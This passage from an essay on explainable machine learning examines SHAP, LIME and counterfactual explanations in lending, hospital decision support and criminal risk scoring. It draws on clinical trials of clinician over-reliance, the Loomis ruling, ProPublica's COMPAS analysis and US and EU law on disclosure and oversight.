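An explanation can also help people find evidence that the model did not use. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a patient, Yaojun, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, his risk would not be high if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to identify which assumption to challenge, although he needs to know a good deal about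 medicine to see why it is wrong.

The best argument for stating reasons is that it helps people find errors in their data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that hers is already lower and that the bank has made a mistake. Some experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the GDPR, saw a similar use for SHAP. They found its charts confusing, but thought customers would at least "know where to further inquire".

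Huang and Grote object that data errors tend to be random, so the explanation may not mention the incorrect item. This is too pessimistic about some errors. If the bank records a debt that Aisha does not have, the false debt will probably count heavily against her and appear among the main reasons. But an error that makes a very good figure look ordinary is much harder to find. Suppose Aisha is 10 points short of approval because the bank mistakenly recorded an average amount of savings, when her actual savings should have earned her 30 points more than the average applicant gets. Savings then have an attribution of zero and do not appear in the letter, although correcting the figure would get her the mortgage. The bank would catch both errors if it showed Aisha the record it holds and asked her whether it is correct, as Huang and Grote suggest.

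## Medicine: explanations given to clinicians

Clinicians who receive a model's explanation understand the model's inputs much better than most loan applicants do, and they can examine the patient before acting. Hospitals and regulators therefore often rely on them to notice when the model is wrong.

### An alert on the ward

For *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a neural network on 284,302 hospital admissions. The network uses 55 features, including vital signs and blood tests, to estimate the risk that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Hospitals have used a similar model.

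Suppose such a model scores a man two days after bowel surgery. The average risk on the ward is 3 per cent and his is 14 per cent, which is above the hospital's threshold, so the software alerts a doctor. She opens a chart of SHAP values, which divide the 11-point difference among the inputs.

| Input | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate, 28 a minute | +5 |
| Oxygen supplied, 40 per cent | +4 |
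| Heart rate, 104 a minute | +2.5 |
| Lactate, 1.6 | +1 |
| Everything else | −1.5 |

The doctor uses the chart to decide what to check first. The nurse says he took the breathing rate just after the patient had walked down the corridor. The doctor counts again, gets 18 and corrects the record, and the estimate falls to 8 per cent. That is a drop of six points, although the bar showed five, because the bar compared the patient with other patients and not with the patient's own corrected reading.

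The oxygen bar is easier to misuse. Oxygen raises the score because staff give more of it to sicker patients. Turning it down would lower the score and could harm the patient. In one of Brown and colleagues' counterfactuals, the patient would leave the highest-risk group if the heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply were lower and the blood pressure higher.

No doctor would turn the oxygen down for this reason, but other causal mistakes are harder to spot. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". One comment praised them as "actionable guidance for patient counseling". But the 15 per cent is a change in the model's output. Only evidence about treatment, such as a clinical trial, can show how much a patient would benefit from lowering their cholesterol.

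The doctor tells the man that the computer raised an alarm about his breathing, that a second count was normal, and that a nurse will check him every hour. He hears her reasons but never sees the chart. If he collapses that night, his family will ask her why she left him on the ward. She cannot answer for the threshold or the reference population, because other people chose them.

In Bovens's terms, the doctor is now both forum and actor, because she has to question the model's output and justify the decision to the patient. A lender that explains a refusal is accounting for its own conduct, whereas a hospital that gives the doctor a chart is passing part of the work of checking to her. A lawyer can also use the chart against her, arguing that she could have seen the mistake in it if she acted on a false alarm, or that it gave her reason to act if she dismissed a correct one.

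Hospital staff want to be able to overrule a system they think is wrong, according to *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of their opinions. Some fear that regulators will use such systems to standardise care even where clinicians disagree, and that less experienced colleagues will follow recommendations automatically.

### Catching a faulty model

The second fear is well founded. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions came without explanations. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

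Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations would help. They randomised 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. Each participant judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. They assessed two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

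| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0 per cent accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2 points does not rule out a modest benefit.

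These explanations were heat maps over chest X-rays, with colour marking the areas that most affected the prediction. They were not surrogates, so the trial provides no evidence about how well LIME or SHAP matches a model. It is still relevant to surrogates because it shows that clinicians can miss a fault that an explanation reveals. The heat maps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age with no bearing on pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. A bar labelled "age" in a LIME or SHAP chart would be easier to read than a coloured patch over a collarbone, but it might also be easier to accept, since older people do get pneumonia more often.

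*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that did use SHAP on patient records. Ten clinicians in Pavia each reviewed ten COVID-19 patients and a model's prediction of whether each patient needed a hospital bed. They saw three explanations per patient, including a SHAP chart, and liked SHAP best for its simplicity. Half of the predictions shown to each clinician were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be. They still agreed with the model 86 per cent of the time on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72 per cent of the wrong ones.

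That figure warrants some caution because the study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and those doctors may have been mistaken. The study also presented the correct predictions first, which may have built trust, and had no group that worked without explanations. It therefore shows that clinicians can go along with a faulty model while looking at SHAP charts, but cannot show that the charts caused this.

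Bergomi and colleagues report that SHAP agreed with the model in all 50 cases, which they call perfect fidelity. SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction, so this result was guaranteed and provides no evidence that clinicians would draw correct conclusions from the individual bars.

### Acceptance, confidence and accuracy

Many studies measure whether clinicians accept a model's advice, which is easily confused with whether the advice helps them. Hur and colleagues (2025) asked 63 surgeons and physicians how much blood to order before an operation, gave them a model's recommendation and asked again. The study measured how far each answer moved towards the recommendation. A doctor who first orders two units, sees a recommendation of four and changes the order to three has moved halfway and scores 0.5. The average score was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP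 plot added, and 0.73 with both a SHAP plot and a written clinical explanation.

The written explanation was clearly more persuasive than the bare plot. But if two units was the right order, the doctor who moved to three made a mistake and still scored 0.5. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know how often the final orders were right.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, measured accuracy and confidence separately. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommended dose and an explanation. The explanations came from an extension of Shapley values that also covers pairs of features. Three specialists set the reference doses.

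| Help given | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Accuracy was higher with the explanation than with the dose alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy improved significantly only among junior clinicians. Senior clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy changed little. The clinicians saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

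He and colleagues then replaced the explanations for ten cases with false ones, made by shuffling features and contributions, and left the recommended doses unchanged. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians, which suggests that a bad explanation can undermine good advice. Their measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so it can't be used to tell how much worse the clinicians' doses became.

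Research on images also suggests that most of the gain in accuracy comes from the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction. It rose to 88.5 per cent when they also had a heat map, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

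Clinicians can also benefit from advice without accepting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had rated every option beforehand. The experiment varied the form of the advice and did not test SHAP.

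| Advice | Physicians who chose a best-rated treatment | Expected result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose that exact treatment only 26.8 per cent of the time. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment instead, for example accepting the fluids but changing the drugs, and these adjusted plans were much more likely to be good than plans further from the advice. A study that recorded only acceptance would have counted these adjustments as failures. However, none of the three formats was significantly better than no advice, so the experiment is better evidence about how physicians use advice than about whether they need it.

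*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the research overall as mixed. In one of the less encouraging studies, from *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of help (Digital Health Insights, 2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the clinicians did best with the prediction alone, and that explanations written by language models raised confidence even when the model was wrong. People relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own view. Hospitals could therefore ask clinicians to record a provisional diagnosis first, although a doctor answering an urgent alert may not have time.

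### Explanations that sound medical

Clinicians have good reasons to dislike a SHAP plot on its own. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts a person's risk of psychosis from interview transcripts. The standard SHAP plot lists single words without their context, and 28 clinical experts gave it 2.18 out of 5 for interpretability. A chart of symptoms combined with a written summary scored 4.32. In the summary, a language model described what the person had said about a symptom, such as persistent guilt, and added a quotation.

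These ratings measure what the experts liked. Fong and colleagues did not test whether the summaries led to better judgements, or whether the experts would notice one that misrepresented the model. Such gaps are common. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) examined 43 papers and found that only 44 per cent proposed any validation centred on the people who would use the explanations.

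How an explanation is presented can matter more than the method that produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported more trust in the other method, apparently mainly because they preferred text to charts. The ten clinicians who assessed the cholesterol statements gave their highest rating, 4.5 out of 5, to a SHAP chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall, not for a particular patient. They rated LIME's explanations of individual patients 3.1.

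Clinicians also tend to approve of explanations that agree with them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular staff, one clinician was pleased that SHAP ranked a blood marker of heart failure first, saying "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a separate project with 112 clinicians and developers, which found that developers wanted to understand the model while clinicians wanted medically plausible explanations.

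He and colleagues added penalties to the regression that produces the explanation, to discourage results their experts considered wrong. In one case, the patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3 and blood glucose had then risen. This combination counted as a reason to lower the next dose in the original explanation, but as a reason to raise it once the penalties were added. Across 40 cases, the share of items that experts judged completely correct rose from 52.5 to 74.3 per cent.

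The dosing model had not changed. If the original explanation misrepresented the model, the penalties may have corrected the explanation. But if the model really was responding to rising glucose in the wrong direction, the new explanation hid a dangerous fault by appearing medically sound. The experts could not tell which had happened by comparing the explanations with medical knowledge. Someone would have to run the dosing model with that combination changed and see which way the dose moved.

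### Reassurance and validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can help to describe how a model behaves in general but cannot justify a decision about one patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to a shadow that a radiologist would recognise or to something irrelevant. The doctor has to guess, and usually assumes it was the shadow. Ghassemi and colleagues call this problem the interpretability gap, which "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean" (quoted by Günther and colleagues).

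Bar charts have the same gap. A doctor on the ward reads a long bar for breathing rate as a sign that the patient is struggling to breathe, but the bar would look the same if the model were partly picking up a nurse's concern. Nurses may count breaths carefully only when a patient already worries them, so an unusual figure can partly reflect that worry.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a related argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). A post-hoc method produces a rationale that may not be the actual reason for the prediction, so it leaves doctors with "ersatz understanding", a mistaken impression that they understand the model. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues also recommended thorough validation, but accepted that explanations can help developers audit a model.

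London had already defended putting accuracy before explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. Many convincing theories about why a treatment should work have also proved wrong. London concludes that doctors should trust a model because careful testing has shown it to be accurate for a particular use, and that demanding an explanation could mean giving up accuracy that benefits patients.

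This is a strong argument against treating a SHAP chart as evidence that a prediction is right, but a weaker argument that validation is enough, because a model can do well on average and badly for the patient at hand. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues compared their model's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. On a scale combining survival with changes in the severity of illness, the recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions overall, but 2.98 points lower for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The second figure is too uncertain to show that the model was worse than the doctors for these patients, but the model's advantage was significantly smaller for them than for everyone else.

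Unlike the evidence for lithium, a model's validation may also stop applying when a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or the way nurses record breathing rates.

SHAP would not necessarily protect unusual patients. The software will draw an equally neat chart for someone unlike anybody in the training data, with nothing to mark the prediction as doubtful. Sivaraman and colleagues found the weakness by testing the model separately on complex cases, which is validation rather than explanation. A doctor may still notice from the chart that an important fact about an unusual patient had no influence on the prediction.

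Finding errors is a better reason to look inside a model. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a system that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. The pattern would have improved the model's score in a test on more data from the same hospitals, but using the model to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Researchers found the problem by reading the model's rules. But they had an interpretable model and time to study it, so the case supports inspecting a model before a hospital uses it more than it supports showing doctors bar charts during a shift.

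The third reply concerns consent. A patient can consent to lithium without knowing its mechanism, provided the doctor explains the likely benefits, the risks and the alternatives. Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients who want to contest an AI diagnosis need to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the staff. Of these, SHAP supplies only some of the information about the data.

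Patients may nevertheless need to know which facts counted in their own case. Suppose the man on the ward has a lung disease and always breathes quickly. If the doctor tells him that his breathing rate caused the alert, he can explain that it is normal for him. He would have nothing to correct if she could say only that a well-tested system rated him as high risk. The explanation helps only if breathing rate actually affected the score, so the consent argument depends on faithfulness more than its supporters usually acknowledge.

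### What the rules require

Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports health professionals' decisions can be exempt if it enables them "to independently review the basis for such recommendations" and the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so the X-ray model in Jabbour and colleagues' trial would have been a device whatever explanations it gave.

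The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. It also recognises that clinicians may not have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, so an alert like the one on the ward would probably still count as a device.

For software that does qualify, the exemption shifts checking from the regulator to the clinician. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians were shown an indication of what the biased model based its output on, but it did not significantly help them. The law gives developers a reason to supply explanations but does not require evidence that clinicians can use them to catch errors.

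Neither the statute nor the guidance sets a test of faithfulness, so a developer does not have to measure how closely an explanation matches its model. The word "basis" arguably implies such a test, because a doctor who reads an inaccurate surrogate has not reviewed the basis of the recommendation. If the software is a device, the FDA mainly considers whether it is safe and effective, which a developer may be able to show without explaining individual predictions.

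A second set of US rules covers predictive tools in electronic health records. In 2024, the federal health department required developers of certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including their purpose, inputs, known risks, fairness checks, external validation and performance (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)). This information is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues wanted clinicians to have. It describes the tool in general and doesn't explain any one patient's score, so it doesn't have to be faithful to how the tool produced that score. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

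Most of the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act also apply between developers and hospitals. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and overrule it. These duties are due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028. They do not prescribe SHAP or any measure of faithfulness, but a hospital could argue that staff cannot interpret an output correctly if the explanation misdescribes it.

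Patients in the EU have a general right to a copy of their data. In October 2023, the CJEU held in case C-307/22 that they can obtain a first copy of their medical records free of charge and without giving a reason. This should include a stored risk score, and the SHAP chart if the hospital kept it, but the hospital does not have to create a chart to answer a request. National consent law adds a right to be told about the treatment. In Germany, for example, section 630e of the Civil Code requires doctors to explain the treatment's nature, risks and alternatives, but it does not mention how software works.

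The strictest standard of accuracy comes from CK's case, which requires an explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied". Hospital patients can rarely use this standard, because it covers only solely automated decisions and a doctor normally makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act generally excludes medical devices, though emergency triage systems may be an exception. A patient might still invoke the GDPR by arguing, as in the SCHUFA case, that staff relied so heavily on the score that the score was in effect the decision. Evidence that clinicians nearly always follow the model would support that argument, but the hospital is most likely to have that evidence.

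## Criminal justice: risk scores and secret models

Courts and parole boards in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to release, and some of the companies that supply the scores keep the formulas secret. The scores predict what a defendant will do over the next few years, so a judge who doubts one can't check it the way a doctor can check a medical risk score, by examining the patient.

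### How a score reaches the judge

The best-known tool is COMPAS, made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software combines their answers with their criminal records. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods article for a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, each defendant gets separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new crime, a violent crime and a missed court date. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

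These scores rank people against a reference group. The software calculates a raw score and compares it with the group's scores, so an 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a new crime. The same raw score can produce a different final score if the reference group changes.

Broward County mainly uses the scores to decide whether to release people before trial. Elsewhere, officials attach them to the report that a judge reads before sentencing, and parole boards may consult them years later. The defendant may see the scores and the answers they are based on, but not how the software weighs those answers.

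### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the shooting into account. The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS bar chart that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

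The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. Loomis's two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing on three grounds that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three.

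Loomis first argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. He relied on a 1977 case in which a Florida judge had imposed a death sentence partly because of a report that the defence had not seen in full. The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison was imperfect, because Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge, along with 21 questions and answers about his past, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). He could correct those answers or point to other evidence that the scores were wrong.

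Loomis also argued that a score calculated from group data denied him an individual sentence. The justices agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but not if the judge weighed it with other evidence.

His third argument concerned gender. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS only compared men's scores with those of other men. Because the formula was secret, neither side could prove its account. The justices held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender.

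The justices did restrict how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and should add five cautions:

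- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
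- Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge had said at a later hearing that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Nobody can test that statement, which is itself an explanation given after the decision. It is also hard to reconcile with the original hearing, where the judge gave the risk assessment as a reason for ruling out probation. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

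### Why a warning is not an explanation

The cautions are the same for every defendant. They may persuade a judge to trust COMPAS less, but the judge can't tell from them how much less, or whether a particular score is too high or too low. Suppose a defendant with a score of 8 has just completed drug treatment. The judge should discount the score if earlier drug use added a lot to it, but not if drug use added nothing. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) make this argument in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. They quote the law professor Brandon Garrett, who points out that judges understand a secret score no better than the defence does.

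A judge who cannot see the weights may also count the same facts twice. The trial judge in Loomis's case said the COMPAS score reinforced other signs of risk, such as his history. But according to Northpointe's guide, the score depends largely on criminal history. Much of the apparent corroboration may therefore have come from the same arrests. A breakdown of the score would have shown how much of it came from those arrests.

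Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of a risk tool on the record. This would be hard with a secret tool. Abrahamson recalled that when the justices asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked, "Few answers were available." The majority had also refused a brief from Northpointe.

The case of Glenn Rodríguez shows that checking the answers on a COMPAS form is not always enough. He noticed a mistake on his form only after a parole board had refused to release him. An early version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. The Wisconsin justices had treated the chance to verify the answers as an important safeguard, but it would have helped Rodríguez only if he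 could also have recalculated the score.

A 2019 Idaho law lets defendants review all the calculations and data behind their own pretrial risk score, and bars the tool's maker from using trade secrecy to block them. The law does not cover tools used only at sentencing or parole.

### A surrogate built from outside

ProPublica wanted to know whether COMPAS treated Black and white defendants differently, but could not inspect the formula. Its reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them with court records and fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants. The regression predicted whether COMPAS would rate someone above "low" from their race, sex, age group, number of previous offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether they were charged with another crime within two years.

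This regression is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the output of a hidden one. LIME can change one fact about a person and run the hidden model again, but the reporters had only the scores of real people, whose age, race and criminal record vary together. They also lacked many of the answers that COMPAS uses.

ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other inputs. By the surrogate's published coefficients, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no previous or later offences has an 18 per cent chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 26 per cent chance if he is Black, which is 45 per cent more. If he has five previous offences, the chances are 45 and 57 per cent, a relative difference of only 26 per cent.

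COMPAS has no question about race. The difference could come from questions whose answers correlate with race, such as those about work, or from a mistake in the surrogate. In the published version of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin and colleagues argued that the cause was a mistake in the surrogate.

Rudin and colleagues began with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum. Age has a fixed negative weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. To test this, they plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age. The people with these scores should have no earlier arrests and nothing else that raises their score, so only age should make their scores differ. If the guide were right, the lowest scores would form a straight line.

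Both scores fell with age, and the yearly drop was smaller at older ages. Each extra year lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score fell by 0.205 a year up to the age of about 22 and by 0.070 a year for the next 13 years.

ProPublica had sorted defendants into only three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Such broad groups can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. Suppose a formula ignores race and deducts 0.05 for each year of age, and that in the middle group the average Black defendant is 31 and the average white defendant is 35. Black defendants in that group will score 0.2 higher on average, and a regression that controls only for age group will show this difference as an effect of race. The Black defendants in the Broward County data tended to be younger.

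Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For one type of model, the typical error for the general score was 0.533 without race and 0.524 with it. Adding race also improved the other models only slightly. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history.

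Their objection to the three age groups is convincing, but their evidence does not rule out a modest racial difference. If two equally large groups differed by 0.2 for reasons not captured by the other inputs, adding the group label would reduce the error by about as much as adding race did here. On their curve, a difference of 0.2 equals the effect of three or four years of age for a young defendant.

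Their reconstruction is also a surrogate. It assumes that COMPAS adds up separate contributions, and it lacks the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the company could verify it. At first, they found that COMPAS depended surprisingly little on criminal history. Northpointe replied that the software counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a clearer relationship between criminal history and the scores began to appear.

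### The company's and ProPublica's positions

In a 37-page critique in 2016, Northpointe had already called ProPublica's regression misspecified and accused the reporters of neglecting differences in reoffending rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had adjusted for later offences and that the racial gap remained. It was testing whether race was related to high scores among otherwise similar people, not trying to predict who would reoffend. This is a fair answer to the complaint about reoffending rates, but it does not address the problem of the age groups.

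The company answered Rudin and colleagues in 2020. It called the equation in its guide an informal description for practitioners and said that agencies using COMPAS already had full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that a reader could reasonably take an equation literally, and that the people being scored did not have the access the agencies had.

The company has also objected to the common claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk assessment uses six inputs, and most of the 137 items serve a separate assessment of a person's needs. The two figures are easier to reconcile if some inputs summarize several answers. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score.

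According to Rudin and colleagues, the company described COMPAS as logistic regression with a few transformed variables. If so, the company could, without a surrogate, show each defendant how much every input contributed, and only secrecy prevents this, as with the German credit scores. Many other criminal justice tools add up points for each factor, so the agencies using them do not need a surrogate either. Researchers have also found that short published rule lists can match the accuracy of COMPAS.

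### Error rates do not reveal the formula

ProPublica based its most famous finding on a comparison of the scores with what defendants did over the next two years, not on its regression. The reporters counted medium and high scores together as "higher".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a higher score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
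| Had a low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows, in which the mistakes harmed Black defendants more often. Northpointe emphasised that a higher score meant about the same for both groups, as in the last row. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed the charge of bias in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

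Both sides' figures can be right because the four rows are mathematically linked. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of people with higher scores who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low. The share of non-reoffenders who get a higher score is then

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

If *v* is 60 per cent and *m* is 35 per cent for both groups, the tool still raises false alarms for 46 per cent of Black non-reoffenders and 28 per cent of white ones, because the groups reoffend at different rates. A tool that makes mistakes can have the same *v*, *m* and false-alarm rate for both groups only if they reoffend at the same rate.

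These figures don't show what the formula contains. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, although anyone could read its formula. An auditor can therefore measure unequal error rates from the scores and outcomes alone, without a surrogate. But a defendant can't learn from such an audit why they scored 8.

The outcome data still have to be correct. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent. The figures in the first and last rows of the table are therefore too high, but the two error rates between them are largely unaffected. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data.

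### When a faithful list does not help

Even if the company published the formula and every defendant received an exact list of what had raised their score, much of the list would concern the past. Loomis could not reduce his 12 arrests, and nobody can change their age at first arrest. Defendants are sentenced on the record they have, whereas a refused borrower may be able to improve their file and reapply.

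The list could also describe the model accurately while the record was wrong. Rudin and colleagues point out that if staff enter 1 per cent of the items on a 100-item questionnaire incorrectly, the average form contains one mistake. They found a man in Broward County who had the lowest possible violence score despite 22 arrests and past charges that included attempted robbery with a deadly weapon. Outsiders cannot tell whether a data error or the formula produced this score. A list of contributions would help to settle such cases if someone also checked the entries against court records.

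Other factors may be accurate and predictive but improper grounds for punishment. The Wisconsin justices recognised that sentencing has purposes besides preventing new crimes, including retribution, and that the risk of reoffending has no bearing on how much blame someone deserves. The two can conflict, since being 19 raises a COMPAS score but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who saw "age" on the list would know why the score was high, but would still have to decide whether the defendant's age should count against them.

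Some factors also raise constitutional objections. Karp (2023) argues that the First Amendment bars courts from considering a person's abstract beliefs at sentencing unless they are connected to the offence, and that factors in general risk tools lack this connection. A faithful list of the factors a tool used would help a defence lawyer raise this objection. The list has to include every factor, because the improper one may not be among the most influential.

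### European law on policing

In the EU, the police generally process personal data under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. In CK's case, the CJEU based the right to an explanation on the words "logic involved" in the GDPR's right of access. The directive's right of access does not include those words, and only a recital mentions an explanation.

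In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), the CJEU derived stronger protection from the right to an effective remedy. The case concerned a directive under which airlines send passenger records to national authorities, who search them for possible terrorists and serious criminals. Software compares the records with databases and "pre-determined criteria", and an official must review each match. According to the judgment, at least five out of six people whom the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches.

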